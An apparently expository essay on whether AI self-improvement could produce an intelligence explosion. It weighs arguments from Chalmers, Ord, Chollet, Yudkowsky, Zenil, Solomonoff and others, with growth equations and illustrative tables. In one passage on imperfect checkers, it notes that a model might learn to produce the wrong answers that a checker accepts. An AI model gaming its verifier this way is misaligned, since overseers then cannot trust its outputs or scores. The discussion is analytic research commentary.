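For Chalmers, a singularity, his word for an intelligence explosion, takes "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation". Each part has its own kind of obstacle:

- **Structural obstacles** prevent any interesting capacity from compounding far enough, for example because returns diminish.
- **Correlation obstacles** arise when a capacity compounds but few others rise with it. Programming ability might explode while the ability to solve scientific or social problems does not.
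- **Manifestation obstacles** keep systems from using an ability they have. A war might destroy the laboratories, or resources might run out. People might forbid the work, or the systems might not want successors.

One structural obstacle is that self-improvement could get stuck at a local maximum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a very different design would be better. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely to stop progress for long. Designs can vary in an enormous number of ways, so there are many ways to improve them, and a designer that sees a promising but very different design can build it directly.

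An emulated lawyer that cannot design AI faces a structural obstacle, and a programmer that improves without getting better at anything else faces a correlation obstacle. Chalmers considers manifestation obstacles the most serious, and thinks the most likely of these is a lack of motivation. He says it is a substantive open question how closely different abilities correlate in artificial systems. He suspects that enough abilities correlate to make any intelligence explosion interesting, but he has no measurements to support this.

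Resource shortages are hard to classify in this scheme. Suppose an AI system has worked out how to train a better successor, but the training needs 100,000 chips and its owner has 10,000. If we say the system is unable to create the successor, its *G*′ is low, and the premise that *G* strictly tracks *G*′ may be false. If we say it has the ability and lacks only the chips, the premise may be true, and the shortage is a manifestation obstacle. Chalmers remarks in a footnote that resource limits could be classified either way, and that the choice won't matter much for his purposes.

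A shortage of resources doesn't affect the proof, whose conclusion covers only what happens when nothing gets in the way, but it does matter for a forecast. If every generation of AI runs short of chips, a theorem about what would happen with enough of them may be correct and still be of little use for predicting the next ten years. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers lists resource limitations with catastrophes as circumstances that keep systems from using their abilities. He had earlier observed that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, such as energy, but thought there would be enough energy for many generations of AI beyond the human level.

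### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues made a similar division in 2026, based on the economics of research. In their model, narrow capability corresponds to *G*, and broad capability, which produces economic output, corresponds to *H*. Of the two, only narrow capability affects whether algorithms improve at an accelerating rate.

For broad capability to accelerate as well, the condition needs an extra term:

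*a* + *bc* + *s* > 1.

The first two terms come from the earlier condition for acceleration. In them, *a* is the elasticity of new discoveries to past ones, *b* is the elasticity of discovery to narrow capability, and *c* is the elasticity of narrow capability to algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how little computing power is needed to reach a given level of ability. The last term, *s*, which Cunningham and colleagues call a superelasticity, describes how the pass-through from algorithms to broad capability changes. If a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms used to raise broad capability by 0.5 per cent and later raises it by only 0.25 per cent, the pass-through has halved, and *s* is negative.

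The condition follows from the growth rate of broad capability, which equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency multiplied by the pass-through. When algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent, its growth rate changes by *a* + *bc* − 1 per cent and the pass-through changes by *s* per cent. The growth of broad capability therefore speeds up only if *a* + *bc* + *s* is greater than 1.

If *a* + *bc* is 1.1, algorithms improve at an accelerating rate. If the pass-through also halves every time algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold, *s* is about −0.3, and *a* + *bc* + *s* is about 0.8.

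| Algorithmic efficiency | Growth rate of efficiency | Pass-through | Growth rate of broad capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 10 | 12.6% | 0.25 | 3.1% |
| 100 | 15.8% | 0.125 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.0% | 0.0625 | 1.2% |

Algorithms improve faster and faster while growth in broad capability slows. If the pass-through kept falling at this pace, *H* would have a ceiling, and broad capability would never reach six times its starting level, no matter how good the algorithms became. With a constant pass-through of 0.25, *H* would be the fourth root, so broad capability would grow a quarter as fast as algorithmic efficiency and speed up whenever efficiency did.

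Whether AI is heading for a ceiling or a slow rise thus depends largely on whether the pass-through is falling. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that it could fall if AI surpassed people at optimising algorithms but ran short of data in other practical fields. They find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Yet their best guess is that the superelasticity for AI capability as a whole is close to zero. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of computing power, over many orders of magnitude. To apply this to algorithms, they have to assume that better algorithms help in the same way as more computing power, and there is some evidence against that.

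A steady rise in the index is also weak evidence about broad capability, because an index can include only tasks that someone can score. More recent evidence has the same problem. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report by METR, which evaluates AI models, on progress at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI help with writing code. That is a sign of a working feedback loop, but benchmark scores don't measure how far the gains extend to work that no benchmark covers.

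### How clean is the cut?

Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division between narrow and broad capability "a strong simplification". They think a real narrow acceleration would probably cover every task whose results are easy to check, including much of mathematics and most programming. Its economic effects would be real but very uneven. Long-standing mathematical problems might be solved and computational chemistry might yield new materials, while messier fields made little progress.

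Progress in self-improvement could also help in other fields. A system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning after release. That algorithm could help with medicine or management, where examples are scarce. One such discovery might end a separation between the two abilities that had lasted for years.

AI research may need broad abilities, which is another difficulty for the idea of a narrow explosion. Someone has to decide which questions are worth asking and notice when an experiment has tested the wrong thing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* (2026) presents preliminary evidence that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research on their own. It also allows that AI might speed up progress without this skill, if the skill is not on the critical path.

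If AI research doesn't require open-ended judgement, a narrow system could keep improving AI while remaining poor at most other work. If it does, a narrow system would stall until it acquired some of that judgement, which is also useful in other fields, so the two abilities would probably rise together. A long explosion in capability could therefore stay narrow only if AI research is unusually self-contained.

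A narrow system that could improve only some of the steps in training could also stall at the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures, the basic designs of models. They also consider it plausible that AI agents will be good at raising benchmark scores but less good at the major breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings. On balance, they think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

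### An explosion of efficiency without an explosion of intelligence

Even the mathematics of an intelligence explosion often concerns something narrower than intelligence. Ord points out that many recent models measure the computational efficiency of AI, which avoids the difficult question of how to measure intelligence. In these models AI can already do research as well as a person. The amount of AI labour is the number of chips multiplied by efficiency. With a fixed stock of chips, efficiency *A* then grows at the rate

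d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>.

Here λ measures how much discovery speeds up when more researchers work at the same time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers. With λ = 0.7, this raises the pace of discovery by 62 per cent, since some researchers duplicate one another's work. With β = 0.5, ideas also get harder to find, which cuts that higher pace by 29 per cent. The growth rate of efficiency ends up about 15 per cent higher than before, and it rises again with the next doubling.

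In the equation, the number of researchers explodes without any single researcher becoming more able. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion. Chalmers similarly distinguished an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines of the same intelligence run faster and faster, and noted that either could happen without the other.

A labour explosion could still transform the world, because ten million competent researchers would get a great deal of work done. They could also try to make AI more intelligent, so Ord regards these models as something of a lower bound on what might happen. But if nobody knows how to train a system to do a certain job well, running more copies of it may not help. Much of AI companies' recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Ord suggests that performance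 on other tasks may level off even with unlimited computing power.

He generalizes the point by calling two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. Intelligence and the logarithm of intelligence are similar. But a measure of progress in one field may not be similar to a broader measure that includes many fields. The narrow measure could go to infinity while the broad one stayed finite, which would only mean that AI had solved that field's problems.

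Sometimes the two measures even describe the same ability. Suppose a system makes one mistake in 100 tasks, and its makers reduce this to one in 10,000. The average number of tasks between mistakes rises a hundredfold, while the share of tasks it gets right goes from 99 to 99.99 per cent. If it stopped making mistakes, the number of tasks between them would become infinite, and its success rate would reach 100 per cent. Ord compares this to a singularity in physics that disappears when one changes the coordinates.

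The measure that matters depends on the work. For a clerk answering separate questions, an improvement in accuracy from 99 to 99.99 per cent is barely noticeable. For a project of 1,000 steps that a single mistake would ruin, the same improvement at each step raises the chance of success from about one in 23,000 to about 90 per cent. A system can therefore become able to do much more even after one measure of its ability has levelled off. But making fewer mistakes would not make it good at work it had never learned to do.

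## The case that both abilities depend on surroundings

On the third view, a mind is one part of a larger system of tools, data, institutions and earlier discoveries, and improving the mind alone achieves little. The best-known defence is AI researcher François Chollet's 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky quoted it at length and answered it point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

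People who hold this view often conflate the claim that surroundings limit what a mind achieves with the claim that they limit how fast minds improve. Only the second claim counts directly against an intelligence explosion.

### Minds as parts of larger systems

Chollet compares a mind to the conveyor belt in a factory. Speeding up the belt does not raise output if the machines beside it run at their old pace, and a better brain likewise needs better senses, tools and surroundings. He argues that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read, and met few mentally demanding problems. Modern engineers have much the same brains and achieve far more. Chollet concludes that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck".

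His comparison keeps the brain fixed and changes the surroundings, so it is good evidence that surroundings matter, but it doesn't show how much a better brain would achieve in our current surroundings. We would need to compare different brains in similar surroundings to learn that. Yudkowsky offers chimpanzees and humans, who evolved on the same planet with very different results. But humans and chimpanzees differ in more than their brains. The writer Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, points out that humans also walk upright, speak, and have hands capable of fine work, and that all of these helped people build a culture. He thinks the brain gets far too much of the credit.

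The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen used a related argument against Chalmers in a 2012 paper, *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*. He argued that intelligence grows out of a constant and rich exchange with the world through sensing and acting, so a closed system could not become superintelligent. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge instead from a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the Global Brain. His argument applies much less to AI that searches the internet, runs programs and controls laboratory equipment. A network of people and machines could also improve itself at an accelerating rate.

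Chollet goes further and denies that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He argues that humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses.

Yudkowsky replies that the real world supplies only a small and orderly selection of all possible problems, and he illustrates the point with coin flips. Suppose a coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time. A program that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is the best possible predictor for this coin and a poor one for most others. An old formula, Laplace's rule of succession, assumes no particular bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of

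(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

on the next flip. Four heads and no tails, for example, give 5/6. After a couple of hundred flips, the rule predicts this coin almost as well as the specialised program does, and it can learn any other bias too. A person can do something the rule can't, such as noticing that heads and tails strictly alternate. Averaged over every possible sequence of flips, all three do no better than chance. In a world that contains patterns, they run from less general to more general, and the theorem gives no reason to think that people are at the top.

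Yudkowsky accepts that every learner needs some experience of its surroundings, but he objects that this doesn't mean it needs so much that everything slows down. A machine, he argues, might learn in three days what takes a person thirty years.

### What a mind can achieve

Chollet argues that if intelligence brought power, people with extraordinary IQs would solve the great outstanding problems and take over the world, but they don't. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, responding to Chollet's essay on his blog, agrees that people who changed history rarely did so by intelligence alone. He mentions William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy whose adult life was rather sad. Vinding makes the same point about the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly wanted to start bombing at once instead of waiting a day. Vinding doubts that a brain like von Neumann's was well suited to taking over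 the world.

This evidence is limited because human brains differ so little. Yudkowsky points out that von Neumann's brain was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, so we can't learn from his career what such a brain would do. We also couldn't have inferred from the cleverest chimpanzee's abilities that no primate would ever reach the Moon. Barak adds that a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it were large and fast enough.

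Even if Chollet is right about geniuses, the example is evidence only about achievement. No genius has been able to redesign their own brain, so we can't learn from their lives what happens when a mind is able to redesign itself.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make the most careful version of this half of the case in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy as electricity and the internet did, with very large effects that take a long time to arrive. They distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (what it can bring about in the world), and they argue that people's power comes more from technology than from raw intelligence. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives the example of AI that passes the bar exam. Lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, so a pass reveals little about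 whether the system would be useful in a law firm. Kapoor made a similar argument in an interview with the Carnegie Endowment. He noted that hospitals still want radiologists and argued that even a capable system gains real-world power only through choices by people and institutions.

All of this is compatible with AI improving quickly. In a companion piece of September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor apply their argument even to AI that improves itself. They write that many limits on its power "are (and should be) external", so a system could not remove them by improving its own design. A software-driven intelligence explosion would therefore be consistent with their argument if the resulting systems still needed permission, customers and equipment to use their abilities.

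The words in brackets turn the forecast partly into a recommendation. Unlike the speed of light, a rule that a doctor must approve every prescription limits an AI system only while people keep the rule, and competition or persuasion may lead them to drop it. Narayanan and Kapoor have not withdrawn the framework, but they accept in the companion piece that parts of it may eventually need revision, at a point further ahead than they think anyone can usefully plan for.

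### Feedback loops that have not run away

Chollet's main argument about improvement is that civilisation is already a self-improving system. Science produces better instruments, computers and methods, which produce more science. Yet he argues that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, that mathematics is moving no faster than in 1920, and that medicine has improved at a steady rate for decades. As knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields. He expects better AI to be one more tool in this process, and progress to stay roughly linear.

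Barak and Yudkowsky disagree about whether scientific progress has been linear, as Chollet claims. Barak thinks it has been accelerating, because computer simulations help physicists and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. Yudkowsky broadly accepts the linear description for recent decades, but he blames badly run institutions and doesn't expect a single unified agent to have that problem. He offers no evidence for this, and today's AI comes from large companies with bureaucracies of their own. He also observes that every new scientist has to learn everything from scratch, whereas a machine could copy what another machine knows. This is a stronger argument, because AI would remove that cause of slow progress.

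Part of the dispute is about scales, as it was with chess ratings. Nobody has a unit for the amount of physics discovered in fifty years, so "about as much" is a historian's judgement. Chollet also makes a claim that can be measured, that no complex real system grows by a constant percentage. Yudkowsky answers that the world economy has done so. The entrepreneur Florent Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, adds that output per person has too, so population growth doesn't account for all of it. These figures refute Chollet's general claim, but they don't show that problem-solving ability grows exponentially, since an economy can also grow by using known methods in more places.

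Vinding gives the example of Intel, whose chips help to design its next chips. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 described the company as a superhuman intelligence that improves itself. Yet Intel did not have runaway growth. Google's revenue, staff and number of servers were all still growing, but by a smaller percentage each year.

The two claims need to be judged separately in this example. A chip company's revenue depends on how many chips people want to buy, so slowing revenue may mean only that the company has reached most of its customers, which limits what it achieves. The chips themselves are better evidence about improvement. They improved exponentially for decades, but only because the industry put in ever more labour and capital, as Thorstad pointed out. So the loop at Intel was real, but it needed growing help from outside to keep its pace. A defender of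 the intelligence explosion can reply, as Yudkowsky did, that the people in such loops did not themselves improve.

Vinding replies that even if a million times as many agents suddenly set to work on better software, progress would soon depend on hardware production and energy. Speeding those up would mean speeding up much of the economy, so whether intelligence can explode would depend on whether the economy can. Vinding grants that economic growth has sharply accelerated before, but thinks recent trends make another such jump doubtful.

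Yudkowsky estimates how much a bottleneck of this kind would slow progress. He imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but can do no new experiments in physics or biology, and whose computers run at the old speed. He guesses that progress would speed up fiftyfold, whereas making only the computers a thousand times faster would speed it up at most fivefold. Both numbers are intuitions, but if they are roughly right, surroundings waste 95 per cent of the extra thinking speed and AI still makes fifty years' progress in a year. A defender of Chollet's conclusion would have to argue that the gain is close to zero. Crivello notes some evidence against that: AI companies paid seven-figure salaries for talented researchers, which would be strange if brains were not scarce.

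Chollet also argues that none of the billions of people who have lived has single-handedly designed an intelligence greater than their own. He expects civilisation as a whole to do it, but doesn't expect any single AI to design one greater than itself. Crivello replies that everything is unprecedented until someone does it, and that whoever builds one greater-than-human AI can run a million copies of it. Yudkowsky cites a game in which Garry Kasparov, then the best chess player in the world, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together in an online forum with the help of four chess masters. He concludes that human groups waste most of their combined brainpower because they can share it only by talking. But chess favours individuals more than research does, because a game is a single line of play that one person can hold in mind, while a research programme divides into thousands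 of separate tasks.

### What a closed system cannot learn

Another argument for the view needs no historical comparison, because it rests on what a system can learn without new evidence. Sebastian Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* applies it to prediction, a skill on which most others draw. An ideal predictor follows Bayes's rule. It starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each hypothesis before any evidence comes in, and revises these probabilities as data arrive. Benthall lists four things that such a system could improve:

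- **Accuracy.** It can calculate the revised probabilities more exactly, but never better than perfectly.
- **Speed.** It can find faster algorithms, up to the limit of its hardware.
- **The prior.** It has no intelligent way to improve this by itself, because a good reason to change a belief about the world has to come from evidence.
- **Data.** Better data have no upper limit, but the system must get them from the world.

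A system that only rewrites its own code can therefore improve its accuracy and speed for a while and then stops. Further progress takes chips and data from its surroundings, and rising costs for these would raise recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for the effort that each further unit of intelligence takes. Benthall shows that if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, Bostrom's equation becomes

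d*I*/d*t* = (*pI* + *q*) / (*uI* + *v*),

where *I* is intelligence and *p*, *q*, *u* and *v* are positive constants. As *I* grows, the rate settles at *p*/*u*, which means a fixed number of points a year. At 10 points a year, going from 100 to 200 takes ten years and going from 200 to 400 takes twenty.

Benthall calls this "not a decisive argument", and it has two large gaps. First, he has not measured how steeply the difficulty of raising intelligence increases. If it increased only with the square root of intelligence, the number of points gained each year would keep growing. Second, an upper limit rules out an explosion only if AI systems are already close to it. Yudkowsky compares an intelligence explosion to a supernova, whose heat is also finite. Present AI systems are nowhere near perfect Bayesian calculation, so they may have a great deal of room for better algorithms on their existing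 hardware.

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, tries to turn the information argument into a proof. Large language models learn to reproduce the patterns in their training text. Zenil considers a series of models in which each trains partly on text from its predecessor. If α is the share of fresh data from the world, *P* the distribution of real data and *Q*<sub>*t*</sub> the distribution that the model produces in round *t*, the next model trains on

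α*P* + (1 − α)*Q*<sub>*t*</sub>.

As α falls towards zero, two things go wrong, one of which is a loss of variety. If a fact turns up in one document in a thousand and the next model trains on a thousand documents, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the fact. In that case, a model that copies its training data exactly will never mention the fact, and neither will its successors.

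The other problem is drift. Each round adds a small random error, and these errors accumulate unless fresh data move the model back towards the truth. The table gives the typical total error that Zenil's equation implies, taking the typical error of one round as 1.

| Share of fresh data | After 100 rounds | After 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| None | 10 | 100 |

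A little fresh data is enough to keep the error from growing forever. Zenil concludes that AI needs permanent contact with the world, not just at the start.

The proof assumes, among other things, that the amount of training data stays the same from round to round. If each model trained on twice as much text as the last, the later errors would be so small that the total would never exceed about 1.4, even without fresh data. Variety would survive too, so collapse isn't inevitable even in a closed system. But such a system still wouldn't improve. This part of the result is more robust because it follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing data cannot add information about the original source, so a model that trains on its own text cannot gain facts about the world that it lacked.

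However, a system can have all the information a task requires and still be unable to do it. The rules of Go fit on a page and contain everything needed to work out perfect play, but nobody can play well just from reading them. Yudkowsky's favourite example against Chollet is AlphaGo Zero, which started with no human games and became far better than any person after playing against itself for three days. Zenil exempts such cases because the rules determine who has won, which gives the program a perfect test. Although AlphaGo Zero generated all of its own training data, the rules still gave it a signal from outside.

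The most important assumption is that each model imitates its predecessor's output without anyone selecting the best of it. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly once in ten attempts, and a checker discards the nine failures. Every word of the next training set comes from the model, but the checker has added information about which attempt was right.

An imperfect checker can still help a model improve in open-ended fields, although Zenil originally argued that only a perfect one would do. If one answer in ten is correct, and a checker accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones, half of the answers it accepts are correct. A model that matches the accepted answers therefore improves from 10 per cent correct to 50. The danger is that in later rounds the model may learn to produce the particular wrong answers that the checker accepts.

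Using another model as the checker may not help much, because models can miss the same errors. In an exploratory test in a later version of the paper, Zenil compared the characteristic errors of different language models. The errors correlated at 0.47 between models from the same family and at 0.29 between families, though part of the correlation may be an artefact of the method.

In that later version, Zenil also draws a more modest conclusion, treating collapse as one possible outcome and arguing that generating one's own training data does not by itself amount to self-improvement. In an experiment, a system that learned from its own evidence became perfectly consistent with that evidence, but its performance on outside tests stayed flat. It kept improving when it received independently verified observations, and it needed fewer rounds when it chose which observations to request than when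 it received them at random.

This last finding is evidence against the idea that surroundings set a fixed pace for improvement. Zenil notes that a more capable system could design better experiments and build better instruments, and so learn more from each interaction with the world. It would still need outside evidence, but less of it for each improvement.

Research on existing systems fits the milder conclusion. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that self-improving systems use, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's own evaluation of its work at the bottom, and find that systems improve more with higher-ranked signals. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. In one study of literary translation across nine models and seven language pairs, self-revision mostly improved fluency and style and was much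 less reliable at improving faithfulness to the original.

### Whether surroundings hold machines near the human level

Chollet predicted that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably become no more capable than a smart person of today. The results of 2026 contradict the idea of a ceiling near the human level, at least in mathematics, where AI systems have solved problems that the best specialists had failed to solve in decades of work.

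A defender of Chollet can fairly point out that these systems learned from the mathematical literature and ran in large data centres that other people had built, which supports the claim that intelligence depends on its surroundings. But human mathematicians had the same literature, as well as computers, and did not find the answers. Machines got further than people in the same surroundings, so the dependence is real, but the limit is higher than Chollet claimed.

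Mathematics is also the field in which surroundings matter least, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. The results therefore barely affect Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about power, since a machine can prove a theorem without access to a hospital or a factory. They are also weak evidence about medicine, where a trial may have to follow patients for years however clever its designer is.

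AI research lies somewhere in between. According to Chen and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code by May 2026, but that choosing which research problems mattered was still a bottleneck. A program can test within minutes whether new chip code runs faster, but testing a new training method on a large model can take months and many chips.

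## How limits on the loop differ from limits on results

Limits on AI that look alike can have very different effects on an intelligence explosion. A slow clinical trial delays what an existing system achieves in medicine, while a slow training run delays the next system and every system after it.

### Four places where a limit can act

Limits on the loop reduce how much a system improves in each round of self-improvement, make each round take longer, or cap the level of ability it can reach. Limits on results instead restrict how much effect the system's ability has in the world.

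Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system starts with an ability of 1, doubles it every round, and produces one unit of results per unit of ability. After ten rounds, ability and results are both 1,024. The table shows what happens if one limit applies from the start.

| Limit | Ability after the time of ten normal rounds | Results at that point | Results after the time of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
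| None | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Results halved | 1,024 | 512 | 524,288 |
| Gain per round cut to 50% | 58 | 58 | 3,325 |
| Rounds twice as long | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Ability capped at 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A limit that halves the results leaves the system one round behind where it would otherwise be, however long the process runs. Limits on the loop have a larger effect as time passes. Smaller gains in each round reduce the results by 94 per cent by the tenth round and 99.7 per cent by the twentieth.

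The limits also differ in what happens once they are removed. Suppose every restriction ends after ten rounds of normal length. The system with halved results already has an ability of 1,024, so its results rise to 1,024 at once. The system with smaller gains has an ability of only 58 and needs five more rounds to reach 1,024. The system with longer rounds also needs five, and the capped one needs four. An unrestricted system would keep doubling in the meantime and stay about 18 times ahead of the system with smaller gains, unless the slower system's owners could copy the faster one's methods.

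Lifting a limit on results doesn't bring the results immediately either. If a law against machines prescribing medicines were repealed, clinics would still need time to start using the machines. But they would only have to adopt a system that already exists, whereas the owners of a slowed loop would still have to invent the improved system.

Results can have a ceiling too. If regulators allowed no more than 10 units of results, ability would still climb to 1,024, and lifting the ceiling would then multiply results about a hundredfold. Anyone watching only the results would have thought progress stopped when they reached 10 units.

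Smaller gains and longer rounds are interchangeable while growth is steady. Ord combines them in the doubling time,

*D* = *T* / log<sub>2</sub> *g*,

where *T* is the length of a round and *g* is the factor by which ability grows in it. A loop that doubles ability every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds. In the illustration, cutting the gain to 50 per cent raises the doubling time from 1 round to 1.7, and making rounds twice as long raises it to 2. When growth accelerates, however, the length of a round has an importance of its own.

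### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter rounds

Ord shows that growth cannot become infinite in finite time if each generation takes some minimum time. This result does not appear in the usual economic models because they use differential equations, in which every gain feeds back immediately.

Suppose ability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its own square. If it grows continuously, as in a differential equation, it reaches infinity after exactly one year. If the gain instead arrives in one step at the end of each year, ability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is still very fast, but ability is only 2 after the first year, when the continuous version reaches infinity.

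Ord compares the steps in AI improvement to those in the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return, so the volume rises in steps of that length. A smooth equation describes such short steps well enough, but rounds of AI improvement can last months or years, which is long enough for the steps to matter.

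His singularity theorem gives two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for infinite growth in finite time, which is what he means by a singularity. Let *T*<sub>*n*</sub> be the length of round *n* and Δ*A*<sub>*n*</sub> the ability it adds. The Zeno condition requires the sum of all the *T*<sub>*n*</sub> to be finite, so rounds must shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. The boundlessness condition requires the sum of all the Δ*A*<sub>*n*</sub> to be infinite, so that ability passes every level if the rounds go on.

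No surplus on one condition can make up for a failure on the other. Ord shows this with two extreme cases:

- Round *n* takes 1/*n* of a year and multiplies ability *A* by 2<sup>*A*</sup>. Starting from 1, ability reaches 2, then 8, then 2,048, and then a number with 620 digits, all in just over two years. But the lengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, so ability is finite at every date.
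- Round *n* takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> of a year and adds only 1/*n* to ability. These lengths add up to about 100.6 years, while the gains add up to infinity, so there is a singularity.

One year before the singularity, the second loop would have completed about 10<sup>200</sup> rounds, but its ability would have risen by only about 461. No physical process could complete rounds that quickly. The theorem therefore identifies which mathematical models reach infinity, but it's a poor guide to which kind of growth would be more dangerous. Ord accepts that real processes will depart from the idealised curves at some finite point, but hopes the division will still be useful there.

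### Solomonoff's model with a minimum round length

The idea of ever shorter rounds is old. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years, and assumed that the pace depended on the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the halving time would fall to two years. Cheaper computing would then make it possible to run more artificial scientists, who would lower the cost further.

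In Solomonoff's equations, the scientific community becomes infinite at a date that depends on spending. If people spend enough each year to buy, at the starting price, machines that match the whole human community of computer scientists, this takes a little under 5 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Very low spending delays the explosion in this model but never prevents it, because the price of computing keeps falling exponentially. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations have broken down, and guessed that the community would instead grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

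Ord retells the idea with simpler numbers. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years.

Now suppose each round must take at least three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to manufacture and test a new chip. The table compares the two versions with a world where people keep doubling computer speed every two years.

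| Years from the start | People alone | Rounds keep halving | No round under three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | 5.7 | – | 512 |
| 10 | 32 | – | about 537 million |

With the three-month floor, growth accelerates for three and a half years and then becomes exponential, at a factor of sixteen a year. If no round could take less than a year, computers would be 512 times as fast after ten years, instead of 537 million times.

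The original argument doesn't need speed to double every round. Ord reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec found a much weaker requirement. If the machines in round *n* are *n*<sup>2</sup> times as fast as the first ones, all the rounds together take only about 1.6 times as long as the first. If they are only *n* times as fast, the total is infinite. But Moravec's version has the same main difficulty, since the time each round takes must still shrink towards zero.

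It seems almost certain that generation time has a minimum, because training, testing and manufacturing all take time. The length of that minimum is much less certain, and Ord doesn't estimate it. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

### How an explosion might slow down

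Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could pass through several phases. At first, human research raises ability exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement becomes shorter and the growth rate climbs. When the rounds cannot get shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a faster rate than at first. Finally, ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

A minimum round length stops growth from accelerating, but growth can continue until ability reaches a cap. In the example with the three-month floor, acceleration stops after three and a half years. If computer speed were capped at a million times its starting level, the fast exponential growth would end within eight years.

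These phases depend on each round multiplying ability by the same factor. If each round instead added a fixed amount, a minimum round length would eventually make ability grow linearly.

An intelligence explosion can stop below the highest intelligence that physics allows. Ord points out that even a perfect silicon chip may fall far short of the physical limits on computing, and a perfect neural network may make poor use of its chips compared with some unknown method. Growing complexity might also hold a system back before it came close to perfection in any respect. Two explosions could therefore stop at very different levels, and one that had stopped might restart after the discovery of a new kind of chip or algorithm.

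None of this makes rapid self-improvement safe. Ord warns that progress could be dangerously fast even if AI only sped up the human pace tenfold and never accelerated it further. In the example, computer speed would then double every 2.4 months and grow 32-fold a year. That is twice the yearly growth factor the self-improving loop reaches at its three-month floor.

### Research steps that must happen in order

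Automation can multiply the number of researchers, but some research steps have to wait for others. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory's robots cheaper to build. No number of today's engineers will double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it, test it and then use what they learned to look for the next one.

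Standard growth models allow for some duplicated work, but they assume that each doubling of the number of researchers raises the pace by the same proportion, so enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. In his model, the effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the amount that people can usefully divide and recombine with current tools. If the tools allow at most 10,000 AI researchers to work usefully together, a million would make progress no faster than 10,000.

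He calls these tools parallelization technology. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would be one example, since engineers could test many changes at the same time. Software that coordinates a team of AI agents is another. Automated research then has three possible outcomes:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard result stands and an explosion can go ahead.
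- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs, but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

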